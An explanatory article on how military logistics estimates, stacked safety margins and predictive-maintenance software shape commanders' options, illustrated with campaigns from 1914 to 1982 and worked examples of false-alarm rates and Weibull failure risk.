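# How Logistics Software and Readiness Estimates Limit Military Commanders' Options

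## How a logistics estimate limits a commander's choices

A logistics estimate is a judgement, made by a military staff or a computer program, of whether, and for how long, a force can carry out a proposed operation with the supplies, transport and repair capacity it will have. Armed forces make these estimates while the commander is still choosing between plans, and keep revising them during the operation. Most of the arithmetic is simple. The staff calculates how much fuel, ammunition and food the force will use in a day and how much equipment will break, then reports whether the available trucks, ships, depots and workshops can deliver and repair enough.

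Staffs may drop a plan that fails the logistics estimate. Commanders choose mostly from the options their staffs put forward, so a wrong estimate can remove a sound option or leave an unsound one on the list. Much of this work now runs through software, and the error may be in a sensor reading, a standard rate or a threshold far removed from the commander.

### The feasibility test in US planning

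Sustainment is the wider task of keeping a force supplied, maintained, moved and manned for as long as an operation lasts. In American usage, the term also covers health care, contracting, financial management and religious ministry, according to *Sustainment*, an advisory paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers who head the US armed services. Readiness is narrower and means a particular unit's fitness for its wartime tasks. US units grade each essential task green if they can perform it to standard, yellow if they can do so only with limitations, and red if they cannot.

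US joint planning, which involves more than one service, has seven steps. The staff receives a task, analyses the mission, develops several courses of action (candidate plans), wargames them, compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one, and writes the order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Logistics* (2023), the main American doctrine on supply in war, gives logisticians work at nearly every step. They sketch how the force would sustain each course of action, then test the sketch in a wargame or simulation. They check whether enough fuel and munitions arrived, and whether the game inflicted losses on supply units as well as on combat units.

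A plan passes the feasibility test if the force can accomplish the mission "using available resources within the time contemplated". When the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviews a finished plan, it must also be adequate (it would achieve the mission), acceptable (the gain is worth the cost and the risk), complete (it settles who does what, when, where and how) and consistent with doctrine. Earlier in planning, staffs also ask whether the courses of action differ enough to offer a real choice.

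The distinction between feasible and acceptable is important. Whether 700 tons a day can cross a mountain road depends on the trucks and the road, but whether to stake an attack on it depends on how much risk is acceptable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines joint planning as the use of military means to reach objectives "within an acceptable level of risk", so someone has to decide what that level is. A planner who builds caution into the feasibility calculation has already made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

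### From a fuel count to a missing option

An estimate of the diesel an armoured brigade needs starts with a soldier or a sensor checking what is on hand, which the company sends up in a logistics status report (LOGSTAT). *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025) describes platoons at the US Army's National Training Center that ran out of time to count and reported "No change". Units also differ over what to count. A report that covers only the fuel trucks leaves out the fuel in a unit's other vehicles, which for a combined arms battalion of tanks and infantry is more than 24,000 gallons (about 90,000 litres) just after refuelling. Brigade planners at the same centre tended to send in the same request every day, whatever the next mission, according to the U.S. Army's *Logistics forecasting and estimates in the brigade combat team*.

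Planning factors draw on other records. A planning factor is a standard rate, such as litres of fuel per vehicle per day, that saves a staff from measuring everything afresh. In the US Army, the Planning Data Branch produces these rates. *Operational Logistics Planner for a Leaner, More Capable Expeditionary Army* (2016), by Reith, Van Drew and Hines, who worked in the branch, describes how it did so. The branch collects data from the organisations responsible for each class of supply, mostly records of supply transactions in current operations. For fuel, it adds a usage profile for each type of equipment, covering hours spent idling, kilometres driven and the share of driving done across country. Analysts check for obvious errors, such as a pair of boots that weighs 50 pounds, and fill the gaps for new equipment with figures from a similar older item. The Army's logistics staff approves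 the rates every year, and the rates go into the Army's planning program and the joint system for planning deployments.

The factor is therefore an average of recent experience, and it will mislead when the next operation is unlike the last. It can also understate need if shortages held down past use. During the Second World War, the War Department cut the European theatre's ammunition requests on the basis of past firing, even though shortages had limited that firing. Roland Ruppenthal describes this in *Retrospect*, the closing chapter of the US Army's official history of supply in Europe.

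The Army's Quick Logistics Estimation Tool, a spreadsheet, then combines the approved factors with a unit's authorised equipment to forecast consumption. As Barron points out, it assumes that all of the equipment is present, in use and fully working. If a fifth of a brigade's tanks are in the workshop, the forecast overstates how much fuel the brigade needs. The same assumption about a transport company with a fifth of its trucks in the workshop would overstate what the company can haul, making a plan look easier to support rather than harder.

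A logistics estimate produces a quantity, and a threshold determines whether that quantity counts as acceptable. Barron writes that units have customarily reported amber as soon as stocks drop below 90 percent and red at 70 percent, and that red may trigger an emergency delivery. The 70 percent threshold is a convention and doesn't mark any physical change in a battalion.

In the last step, the staff compares the feasible courses of action and recommends the best one, so a plan that failed the feasibility test is left out of the comparison. Doctrine does not require the staff to drop a plan so abruptly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to ask whether a revised supply arrangement would make the plan workable, and they hold that the commander's judgment "is paramount in all situations". But commanders cannot judge a plan that nobody briefs to them, and a staff short of time has good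 reason to focus on the plans that passed.

### What the final number mixes

Suppose the estimate is that the brigade can advance for six days. Physics and geography determine part of that figure, since a quay has room for only so many ships and supplies take time to travel. In 1944–45 the US Army had to keep 135 days' supply of tanks on the way to its units in Europe, and no commander could shorten that pipeline by being bold. *Retrospect* calculates that this came to nearly 2,000 tanks, with about 4,000 authorised and 11 percent of them to be replaced each month.

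A logistics estimate rests partly on assumptions about how hard the enemy will fight, when a port will fall and how many trucks will break down. Ruppenthal found that the engineers' tables of labour and materials, for rebuilding a length of quay for instance, had worked very well, but that choosing what to assume about the battle remained a matter of judgement. *The Tyranny of Logistics*, another chapter of the same history, records that Allied planners in June 1944 thought port capacity would be barely enough, and only if the armies captured the ports on the forecast dates.

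Part of a logistics estimate is policy, meaning the risk of running short that somebody is prepared to accept. In *Beyond Just-In-Time*, Tarlton and Cardenas (2025) describe an exercise in which the US 1st Armored Division fought a simulated war. The division's staff had used its estimates to work out "logistics limits of advance", the distance the force could go before supply sites had to move up behind it. When emergency requests for resupply began to come in on the first day, the staff checked them and found that every brigade had more than two days of supply and that none of the emergencies was real. The two officers blame habits from the war on terrorism, when units were used to full stocks. The view that two days of supply is too little is a preference, which a commander may share or overrule.

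### False assurance and false limits

A false assurance is a mistaken estimate that a force can support an operation, and a false limit is a mistaken estimate that it cannot.

A staff officer who tells an impatient general that the fuel will run out on the fourth day may be doing the most useful work in the headquarters, because false assurance can destroy an army. Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812, and hunger and the death of his horses did much of the damage before winter came. Barbesino (2025), drawing on research by Ti and Kinsey, reports that poor logistics hindered the Russian advance in Ukraine and exposed flaws in prewar planning. According to the U.S. Army's *Theater Sustainment Transformation*, Russian forces relied too much on railways and struggled when an offensive depended on road transport. The U.S. Marine Corps' 2023 logistics doctrine treats Russia's inadequate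 supply system as a major factor in whether Russia could achieve its war aims (Breaking Defense, 2023). American commanders in 1944 and 1945 had richer supplies but still "had reason to regret" their attempts to ignore what Ruppenthal calls the iron laws of logistics.

The harm from a false limit is harder to see. The commander waits for stocks to build up, takes a slower route or calls off the attack, which gives the enemy time. A false limit can also waste the transport that the estimate was meant to protect. In an example from Barron, each battalion in a brigade reports a need for 5,000 gallons of fuel that it has no room to store. The brigade then asks its division for more than 15,000 gallons, and four fuel trucks with eight soldiers make an unnecessary trip.

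Staffs also hear about their optimism far more often than about their caution. When a force outruns its supplies, everyone knows it and somebody has to answer for it. But nothing reveals the error if a staff drops a plan that would have worked, because the operation never happens. This imbalance is a reason to expect safety margins to grow.

### Three margins of 10 percent

Safety margins can add up to more than anyone intended. Suppose an advance needs 600 tons of supplies a day, and the best estimate is that the available trucks and roads can deliver 700. A transport officer cuts the capacity estimate by 10 percent for breakdowns. A movement planner cuts the reduced figure by another 10 percent for bad roads and air attack. A supply officer raises the demand estimate by 10 percent in case the fighting is heavy. Estimated capacity is now 700 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 567 tons a day, and estimated demand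 is 600 × 1.1 = 660. The daily surplus of 100 tons has become a shortfall of 93, so the staff marks the plan infeasible.

| Margins applied | Capacity (tons a day) | Demand (tons a day) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 600 | +100 |
| One, on capacity | 630 | 600 | +30 |
| One, on demand | 700 | 660 | +40 |
| One on each | 630 | 660 | −30 |
| Two, on capacity | 567 | 600 | −33 |
| All three | 567 | 660 | −93 |

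The plan is feasible with any one of the margins applied, but not with two. Each planner's margin is sensible on its own, but together they require capacity 36 percent above need (1.1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.36), a figure that no planner chose and no commander approved. An advance that needs 600 tons a day would pass the estimate only if the road could carry 815.

If each 10 percent represents one standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error, and the three errors are independent, they partly cancel. Their combined standard deviation is √(70² + 70² + 60²), or about 116 tons. The surplus of 100 tons is 0.86 of that, so on a normal curve the plan has roughly an 81 percent chance of meeting its daily need. One commander might refuse those odds, while another who expects a stronger enemy next week might accept them, but neither can weigh them if the estimate only labels the plan "infeasible."

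The assumption that the errors are independent is optimistic, because an enemy can make everything go wrong at once. The Modern War Institute's *The Glass Backbone* describes how Ukrainian rocket strikes on ammunition depots and rail hubs forced Russia to move its supply sites further from the front, which slowed artillery resupply and reduced its volume. If the same attack that blocks the roads also prolongs the fighting, capacity falls as demand rises. If all three errors in the example move together, they add up to 200 tons and the chance of success drops to about 69 percent. A fair defence of stacked margins is that they come closest to being right in the circumstances planners fear most.

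Whether the force can be supplied also depends on how long the operation lasts. Even on the pessimistic figures, a four-day advance is only 372 tons short in total, and the force might be able to stockpile that much forward beforehand. Over two months, the shortfall exceeds 5,500 tons.

Real staffs also stack their margins. *Retrospect* describes how the American armies in Europe, unsure of future deliveries, ordered more than they needed as insurance, and how the supply services' separate "minimum" claims on manpower always added up to more than the authorised total. In the invented case, the staff could instead have reported 700 tons against 600 and listed the three margins beside those figures for the commander to accept or strike out. US doctrine already calls for something similar at higher levels. A commander who cannot close a shortfall reports it and its risk to the Chairman of the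 Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Joint Chiefs look for a way to resolve it.

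## Campaigns shaped by logistics estimates, 1914 to 1982

Historians know a good deal about how twentieth-century staffs reached their logistics estimates because officers kept the papers and later argued over them in print. Four campaigns show what happened when commanders accepted these estimates or went ahead despite them.

### The Kaiser's question, August 1914

On 1 August 1914, as Germany mobilised against both France and Russia, its ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm II saw a chance to fight Russia alone. He told Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, to turn the whole army east, and Moltke answered that it could not be done.

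That answer rested on a railway timetable. The German war plan sent most of the army west, and the staff had scheduled 11,000 trains to take it there at ten-minute intervals, according to an account quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz (2018). Moltke told the Kaiser that the arrangements had taken a year of labour and could not now be changed. In HistoryNet's version of the exchange, he said an army sent east would arrive as "a disorganized mob of armed men with no arrangements for supply". The Kaiser replied, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," meaning the elder Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870.

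The choice disappeared within hours, since Britain had made no such offer and the Kaiser let the western advance proceed. By then he had already used the estimate in his diplomacy. Weapons and Warfare reproduces his telegram to King George V, in which he cited "technical reasons" for not countermanding mobilisation but promised to employ the troops elsewhere if Britain guaranteed French neutrality.

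Moltke had not consulted Hermann von Staab, the railway officer who would have had to redirect the trains. Staab heard of the conversation only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. The military historian Tsouras recounts that in 1925 Staab published a book of tables and charts to show that he could have moved four armies, a million men, to the east in ten days. The railway staff had also practised rerouting trains every year, in case lines were broken or the strategy changed.

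Staab was defending his department's reputation, and he had years to work out his answer to a question that Moltke answered on the spot. The General Staff had scrapped its eastern deployment plan in April 1913, so Staab had no current timetable to switch to in August 1914, although Tsouras writes that the army had a second plan, for an attack in the east, and had prepared it with equal care. The best practical evidence is that Moltke moved two corps by rail from the western campaign to East Prussia later that month. This shows that German railways could redirect troops in wartime, though two corps are a much smaller force than four armies.

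Moltke also objected on military grounds that France was mobilising and might attack a frontier he had stripped of troops. His "cannot" therefore reflected a real difficulty with the trains, his fear of a French attack, and his own staff's decision sixteen months earlier to keep only one plan up to date. If the limit was false, that decision had helped to create it.

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. According to RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011), each country had a contingency plan that depended on moving troops long distances by rail, and once a government ordered mobilisation, the plan, rather than the politicians, determined what happened next. The German plan is the clearest example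 because it required an attack through Belgium in the first days.

Taylor's critics reply that the politicians understood what mobilisation would mean and ordered it anyway. The American historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued along these lines, and contributors to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on his work (2017) were still debating "war by timetable" a century later. One of them reads Trachtenberg as showing that Germany was reacting to Russian moves, and that Russia and France knew what they were risking. Stevenson (1999), in *War by timetable?*, examined the competition in railways before 1914. The exchange between Moltke and the Kaiser gives Taylor only partial support. The timetable narrowed the Kaiser's choice on one evening, but he had approved a policy of war on two fronts long before the timetable was printed.

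### Barbarossa, 1941

Late in 1940, the staff of General Eduard Wagner, the German army's quartermaster general, estimated that the army could advance roughly 500 kilometres into the Soviet Union before it had to stop and let the railways and depots catch up. The historian Megargee puts the objectives at 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres from the start lines. The invasion force had three million Germans, 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses. Soviet railways used a different gauge, so German trains could not run on them until engineers had moved the rails. Until then, the army would rely mostly on trucks.

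A fixed number of trucks delivers less per day as the distance grows. Suppose a fleet can carry 10,000 tons at a time and each truck covers 200 kilometres a day. When the front is 100 kilometres from the railhead, every truck can make a daily round trip, and the army receives 10,000 tons a day. At 300 kilometres a round trip takes three days and daily deliveries fall to about 3,300 tons. At 500 kilometres they fall to 2,000. On longer trips the trucks also burn more of the fuel they bring, and more of them break down. Wagner's limit came from this kind of arithmetic, and bolder action at the front would not have extended it much.

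The army's planners did not refute the figure, but assumed that the German army would destroy the bulk of the Red Army within the 500 kilometres, west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, and that anything beyond would be pursuit against weak resistance. This assumption about the enemy made the campaign look feasible without extra trucks, and the planners chose it at least partly for that reason. Megargee judges that supplies of men, equipment and munitions were barely sufficient even for the short war the generals expected.

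No single officer below the German high command was responsible for the whole estimate. The Other Side of History's *Operation Barbarossa from a Modern Logistics Planning Perspective* (2025) says that General Gercke ran rail and water transport and Wagner ran motor transport, and that Gercke had no authority over the navy or air force. According to nltoday's *Operation Barbarossa*, a short and unsourced summary, the logistics office was the only part of the high command to object to the first plan, and it expected breakdowns to begin around Minsk.

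Early in the advance, motorised units in the north covered 200 miles (320 kilometres) in five days, according to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR’s railway system*, but then the supply trucks became entangled with columns of marching infantry. By 10 July the leading tanks were within eighty miles of Leningrad but could not mount a full attack. In the centre, the army took Smolensk in July, paused, and began its last offensive against Moscow in October. It stopped short of the city in December.

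The historian R. H. S. Stolfi disputes that supply ruled out a quicker victory. As quoted in the online discussion *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, he argues that the Germans had converted the railway as far as Minsk by early July and to Smolensk before the end of the month, and so could have supported a drive on Moscow before the middle of August. These completion dates are useful evidence, but they do not show how many trains a day could use the line, or how many of those the army needed just to feed itself and replace its losses. Stolfi may be right about a limited force. It is much harder to believe that the whole army group could have gone on without a pause, which Wagner's staff had said would be necessary.

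People outside Germany made similar estimates. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* looks back at a wartime estimate of German supply and transport problems in 1941, made when the Allies urgently wanted to know whether Germany could defeat the Soviet Union the following spring.

### France, 1944

The planners of Overlord, the Allied invasion of France, drew phase lines on the map to mark how far they expected the armies to have advanced by a given day. The lines were guesses, but much of the supply planning depended on them. The staff used them to estimate when each port would fall, and therefore how many tons could come ashore and how many divisions could fight. According to *The OVERLORD Logistical Plan*, a chapter in the US Army's official history, planners wanted 10,000 tons a day by the third day after the landing and 18,000 by the eighteenth. But they expected the port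 of Cherbourg to handle only 3,750 tons a day even a month after it opened, and they did not expect the Brittany ports to help before the sixtieth day after the landing.

Some of the lines may have been close to arbitrary. Schwamberger (2020), in the forum thread *Tactical innovation PRIOR to the Bocage*, quotes another contributor on Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, the British commander of the invasion's ground forces. According to that contributor, Montgomery cared only about the line for the ninetieth day, and a staff officer remembered being allowed to space the earlier lines as he liked. The story is third-hand, but it is consistent with how poorly the intermediate lines matched events. The table uses the dates from Roland Ruppenthal's *The Tyranny of Logistics*, counted in days after the landing of 6 June (D-Day).

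| Place | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First line inland, set for D+20 | D+20 | D+49 |
| River Seine | D+90 | D+79 |
| Paris | D+135 | D+80 |
| German border near Aachen | D+330 | Mid-September, about D+100 |

The armies spent seven weeks almost stationary, then covered seventy days' worth of planned advance in thirty, far faster than engineers could extend railways and pipelines behind them. This uneven pace caused the supply problem; reaching the Seine eleven days early did little harm. Roh (1988), in *Operational Pause vs. Offensive Culmination*, explains that the plan called for a halt of at least a month at the Seine to build up a base. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, found almost no organised resistance there and kept going. Ruppenthal, in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy*, calculates that the armies crossed 260 days' worth of phase lines in the 19 days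 between 25 August and 12 September. On 4 September the supply services were supporting sixteen American divisions 150 miles beyond the Seine, though they had planned to support twelve at the river itself.

In mid-September 1944 the US First Army was receiving about 3,300 tons a day and General George Patton's Third Army about 2,500, roughly half of what they needed. By then the staff had immobilised three newly arrived divisions to haul supplies with their trucks. Ships were arriving faster than the ports and beaches could unload them, and more than a hundred were already waiting early in September. Port troops also had so few trucks left that supplies were piling up on shore.

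Montgomery and Patton each believed he could shorten the war if he had first call on supplies. Montgomery wanted a single thrust in the north, and early in September the supply staff at SHAEF, Eisenhower's headquarters, studied whether such a thrust could reach Berlin. It would need the equivalent of 489 truck companies, 142 more than the 347 available. The staff thought it could raise another 181 by taking trucks from fighting units, and that an airlift of 2,000 tons a day would do the work of 60 more. On paper that more than covered the shortage, and the staff concluded that the operation was possible.

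Sending a single corps of three American divisions to Berlin on reduced supplies would have stranded ten American divisions without transport and left twelve more inactive. The study also assumed that both army groups would be on the Rhine by 15 September and that the port of Antwerp would already be unloading 1,500 tons a day. Neither happened, and Ruppenthal concludes that the thrust was "quite infeasible". Eisenhower rejected the thrust and advanced on a broad front, shifting supply priority from one army to another.

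In *Supplying War*, first published in 1977, the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld argued that the planners had been far too cautious and that the armies did well because commanders ignored the logistic plan. His chapter on the campaign, *War of the accountants* (2023 in its online edition), opens with a survey of earlier wars that finds no clear link between preparation and success. Napoleon won in 1805 and 1809 with almost no preparation, then prepared more thoroughly than anyone before him for Russia in 1812 and lost. The comparison is weaker than it looks because invading Russia was a harder task and called for more preparation.

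SHAEF had tested whether the Allies could supply a drive on Berlin. Van Creveld reworked the transport figures for an advance only as far as the nearer Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. He found that the Allies could perhaps have supplied this in September, though he doubted that such a cautious supply organisation would have managed it.

A rough calculation from SHAEF's figures shows how much the need for trucks depended on the destination. Essen, in the Ruhr, is about a third as far from the railhead at Brussels as Berlin is. If the need for trucks fell in proportion to distance, the five corps in the Berlin study would have required about 160 companies to reach Essen. The true figure would be higher, because loading and unloading take as long on a short trip as on a long one, but even half the Berlin requirement would be 245 of the 347 companies available. The rest would have had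 to supply every other army and clear the ports. The calculation also leaves out any fighting on the way.

In the official history, Ruppenthal had answered the charge of excessive caution nearly twenty years before van Creveld made it. He conceded that the supply services had delivered far more than planners had thought possible, but denied that this showed the estimates were wrong. The services had done it by neglecting the ports, hauling supplies in the armies' own trucks, and sending forward little replacement equipment. By mid-September tanks and trucks were badly worn, and forward units had almost no spare parts. He argued that a force can operate this way for a few weeks but suffers the consequences afterwards.

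Later replies address van Creveld's method as well as his conclusion. The historian Lynn objects that he leaves out naval warfare and the American experience, which "probably warps some of his conclusions". Davie admires the book in *Supplying War*, a review for its fortieth anniversary, but regrets that it excludes amphibious operations. The omission matters for van Creveld's verdict on 1944, when nearly everything the American armies used had come across a beach or through one damaged port. Roh defends Eisenhower on other grounds, arguing that he was right to fear reaching the point at which an attacker is no longer stronger than the defender, because a lone spearhead that ran out of supplies deep in Germany might have been lost. By contrast, Major Patrick Williams of the US Marine Corps faults the planners. In *A Marine Corps Logistician Examines Logistics Planning and Execution During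 Operation OVERLORD*, he criticises poor supply planning, confused command and the decision not to seize key Brittany ports.

Montgomery's own staff disagreed about the single thrust. His chief of staff, Freddie de Guingand, opposed it, while his chief administrative officer, Miles Graham, maintained that it could be supplied. Several German generals said after the war that the thrust would have succeeded, but they were judging the weakness of their own front and had no reason to know how many trucks the Allies could spare.

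The planners had a mixed record. Their phase lines were poor forecasts, too cautious at some points and too optimistic at others. They were right that the armies could not keep up the August pace, but the Berlin study was far too optimistic in assuming that Antwerp would be unloading cargo by 15 September. The British had captured the docks early that month, but the Germans still held the river approaches. By late September planners thought that the port might not open before 1 November, and the first Allied cargo ships did not dock until the end of November. Strong evidence indicates that Berlin was out of reach. Whether the Ruhr was also out of reach is still open to question, and the answer depends as much on German resistance in September as on trucks.

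### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. Britain was about 8,000 miles (13,000 kilometres) away, and the nearest airfield its forces could use was on Ascension Island, roughly halfway. Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, recalled in his memoir *One Hundred Days* (1992) that the US Navy considered a British recapture a military impossibility and that the Ministry of Defence generally thought it too risky. The reasons for doubt included supply over that distance and the small number of aircraft and troops. John Nott, the defence secretary, was also sceptical. Admiral Sir Henry Leach, the head of the Royal Navy, had given Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher the opposite advice on 31 March, telling her that he could assemble a task force within days. She accepted his word over the doubts of others, and the first ships left Britain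 on 5 April.

Britain assembled much of the supply system for the Falklands campaign after the first ships had sailed. The government requisitioned or chartered around fifty merchant ships, including the liners *Canberra* and *Queen Elizabeth 2*, and dockyards fitted some of them with helicopter decks within days. Soldiers had loaded the first ships so hastily that they had to sort and repack much of the cargo at Ascension Island. The United States let Britain use the airfield there and supplied fuel and missiles. For the first raid on the runway at Stanley, the Falklands' capital, the Royal Air Force used eleven tanker aircraft to get one bomber to its target and back.

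Woodward's staff made their own estimate, which set the campaign's timetable. They expected ships and aircraft to wear out in the South Atlantic winter, so the land battle had to be over by about the end of June. To leave enough time for the fighting, the troops had to land in the second half of May. They landed on 21 May. Four days later an Argentine missile hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, which sank with three of the force's four heavy-lift Chinook helicopters, and many soldiers then had to walk across the island. When the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, some British guns had very little ammunition left.

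An operation with an even chance of failure can still succeed, so Britain's success does not prove the sceptics wrong, although it is often taken as proof. Several Argentine bombs hit British ships without exploding, and the loss of a carrier might have ended the campaign. Historians still disagree about how narrow the margin was. The sceptics do seem to have underestimated how quickly Britain could convert merchant ships, which made the shortage of naval transport much less limiting than peacetime figures implied. Woodward's fear that his ships would wear out was better founded than the concern about transport.

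### Estimates that people could dispute

In all four campaigns, others could challenge the estimate because its author was known and the arithmetic was simple enough to redo. Staab used train tables to dispute Moltke's estimate. Van Creveld could rework SHAEF's study for a different destination because the staff had recorded the number of truck companies and the date it expected to have Antwerp. An officer who doubted Woodward's deadline could have asked him which ships would fail first.

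That did not guarantee that anyone would challenge an estimate when it would have mattered. The Kaiser never heard from Staab, and the German army's leaders knew Wagner's figure and planned around it. Eisenhower was better served in September 1944, when his staff told him how many divisions he would have to immobilise to send three to Berlin, and his most senior subordinates argued with him about it for weeks.

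## How predictive maintenance turns sensor data into availability

In 1982 Woodward's staff relied on experience to judge how long their ships and aircraft would last in the South Atlantic winter. Armed forces now want software to estimate from sensor readings how long individual parts will last, so that planners know how many aircraft or trucks will be working next week. That number goes into the logistics estimate. If the software flags sound machines as faulty, the commander has too few to plan with and may rule out operations that are feasible. It can also miss machines that are about to break down, so that the commander counts on more than will be available.

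### Four ways to maintain a tyre

*Military Readiness* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, uses a vehicle tyre to explain three approaches to maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, the crew replaces the tyre after it fails, which may happen at speed and far from a workshop. Scheduled (or preventive) maintenance means replacing it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance uses sensor data and the history of similar tyres to estimate when this one will wear out, so the workshop can order a replacement and book the vehicle in beforehand.

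Condition-based maintenance lies between the last two. For example, a mechanic measures a tyre's tread and replaces the tyre once the tread is below a limit, without forecasting when that will happen. The US services use "condition-based" and "predictive" loosely, and GAO's definition of predictive maintenance covers both. A single aircraft may use every approach, because mechanics can sensibly wait for a reading lamp to fail, but it would be reckless to do so with a gearbox.

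### From a sensor reading to a grounded aircraft

In a good worked example from civil aviation, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) tried to predict the remaining useful life (RUL) of compressors that supply air to airliner cabins (*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*). The aircraft recorded speeds, pressures and temperatures several times a second on every flight.

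Wear is hard to detect from raw readings. The most useful measure was surge margin, which is how far the compressor is operating from the point where its airflow becomes unstable. Surge margin shrinks over thousands of hours as the blades erode and get dirty, but it changes by about as much between climb and descent on a single flight. The researchers therefore compared only readings taken in similar conditions and averaged them over time. From these averages they calculated the compressor's present health and how fast it had declined, two numbers that a model can use as features.

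The remaining-life model then matched these features against the histories of earlier compressors to estimate how much life was left. One version also gave a range around its estimate. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing a compressor when the lower end of that range crosses a safety threshold.

After the alarm, someone in a military unit inspects the part, orders a new one or withdraws the machine. Withdrawing it lowers the mission capable rate, the share of time that equipment can perform at least one of its missions. A new part is not always available. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional spares for predictive work on the KC-135 tanker, and new parts can take days to years to arrive. Depots also depend on units handing in worn parts to overhaul, and a unit that orders early has nothing to hand in yet. Without a spare, the unit must either keep flying the suspect aircraft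 or ground it while it still works.

### The chance of failure on the next mission

Where no sensor tracks wear, an analyst can use the ages at which earlier parts failed. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, which gives the share of parts still working at age t as

S(t) = exp[−(t/η)^β]

The scale η is the age by which about 63 percent of the parts have failed, and the shape β describes how the risk of failure changes with age. If β is above 1, older parts are more likely to fail. If β equals 1, age makes no difference, and replacing an old part with a new one gains nothing. If β is below 1, new parts are more likely to fail, usually because of manufacturing or fitting faults, so early replacement increases the risk.

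A commander needs to know the chance that a part which has already lasted t hours will fail during a mission of m hours:

P = 1 − S(t + m)/S(t) = 1 − exp[(t/η)^β − ((t + m)/η)^β]

If η = 1,000 hours and β = 3, a part with 200 hours of use has a 0.8 percent chance of failing during a 50-hour mission, and one with 800 hours has a 9.7 percent chance. If an aircraft needs 20 such parts and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails during the mission is 14 percent when all of them have 200 hours of use and 87 percent when all have 800.

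### Fifty-eight alarms, nine failures

Suppose software monitors one part in each of 1,000 vehicles, and 10 of those parts will fail in the next 50 hours. The software flags 90 percent of the failing parts, or 9. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 49, so only 9 of roughly 58 alarms are correct.

The developer could truthfully call this model 95 percent accurate, but failures are so rare that a program that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent accurate. Most of the model's alarms are false for the same reason. It flags only a small share of the 990 sound parts, but those still outnumber the bad parts it flags, which are nearly all of the 10.

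The model gives each part a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it flags the vehicle. The table shows what happens at different thresholds if the unit withdraws every flagged vehicle. It assumes that the scores of healthy and failing parts follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, positioned to match the example.

| Sound parts wrongly flagged | Failures caught | Alarms | Vehicles reported available | Failures still to come among them |
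|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.3 | 17 | 983 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 58 | 942 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 108 | 892 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 208 | 792 | 0.2 |

The vehicles are the same in every row. Moving from the 1 percent setting to the 20 percent setting reduces the number reported as available by 191 and prevents two or three breakdowns. The sensor data can't determine which setting is right. Moving from 1 to 5 percent adds about 23 needless withdrawals for each extra failure caught, and moving from 5 to 10 percent adds about 100. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a helicopter gearbox, whose failure can kill the crew, but not for a truck's alternator just before an urgent convoy. The maintenance office that sets the threshold makes this choice for the commander, who is told only that 792 vehicles are available.

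False alarms are a bigger problem for machines with many monitored parts. If an aircraft has ten such parts, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 40 percent of sound aircraft will have at least one false alarm. Inspecting flagged machines before withdrawing them helps a great deal. A second, independent check as accurate as the first would cut the 49 false alarms to two or three and still confirm 8 of the 9 real faults.

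Predictive maintenance can produce a smaller share of false alarms than in this example. One airline told GAO that more than 95 percent of its predictive maintenance alerts were valid. To match that while still catching 9 failures, the model in the example could wrongly flag only about one sound part in 2,000, a hundredth of its current rate. An airline might also reach 95 percent by waiting until the signs of wear are plain, which leaves less time to get a replacement part.

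### What early replacement hides

Suppose the unit replaces all 58 flagged parts, and the one failing part that the model missed then breaks down. The maintenance record will contain 58 removals and one failure. Nine of the removed parts were about to fail, but the record doesn't show which nine.

If an analyst counts the 58 removed parts as survivors, the failure rate over 50 hours appears to be one in 1,000, a tenth of the real rate, and a planning factor based on that figure would provide too few spares. Counting them all as failures gives 59 failures per 1,000 parts, nearly six times the real rate. Statisticians have standard methods for parts whose full lifetime nobody observed, but the usual ones assume that the reason for removal was unrelated to how close the part was to failing. That assumption doesn't hold here, because the parts were removed in response to alarms about failure.

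The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, reported in June 2022 that the department had no standard way to identify parts that units had removed because of a forecast. The airline data have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe their compressor histories as run-to-failure records, but the 18 complete ones ended in planned removals. A model trained on them predicts when an airline would remove a compressor, which may be well before it would fail.

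Workshops can recover some of the lost information by taking removed parts apart and recording what they find. Where a failure would be harmless, a unit can also leave a random sample of flagged parts in service and see whether they fail. This would be too dangerous with a part such as a rotor gearbox.

### Forecasts outside their training conditions

A model trained in peacetime learns from peacetime wear, but in war aircraft fly more often and carry heavier loads, and vehicles spend more time off the road. If an hour of wartime use wears a part as much as two hours in peacetime, the risk in the Weibull example rises from 9.7 to 19.5 percent, while software that still counts clock hours reports 9.7 percent. Dust and heat can change both the rate of wear and the sensor readings, so the model may also flag sound machines because their readings differ from those in its training data.

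Repair habits also change when spares run short. Mechanics take parts from one aircraft to fix another, postpone inspections and patch damage. Unless the usage record moves with the part, the software will get the part's age wrong. Data may also stop arriving. Navy officials told GAO that ships already had limited bandwidth for sending sensor data ashore, and that the Navy had increased readings on some equipment from one an hour to one a second.

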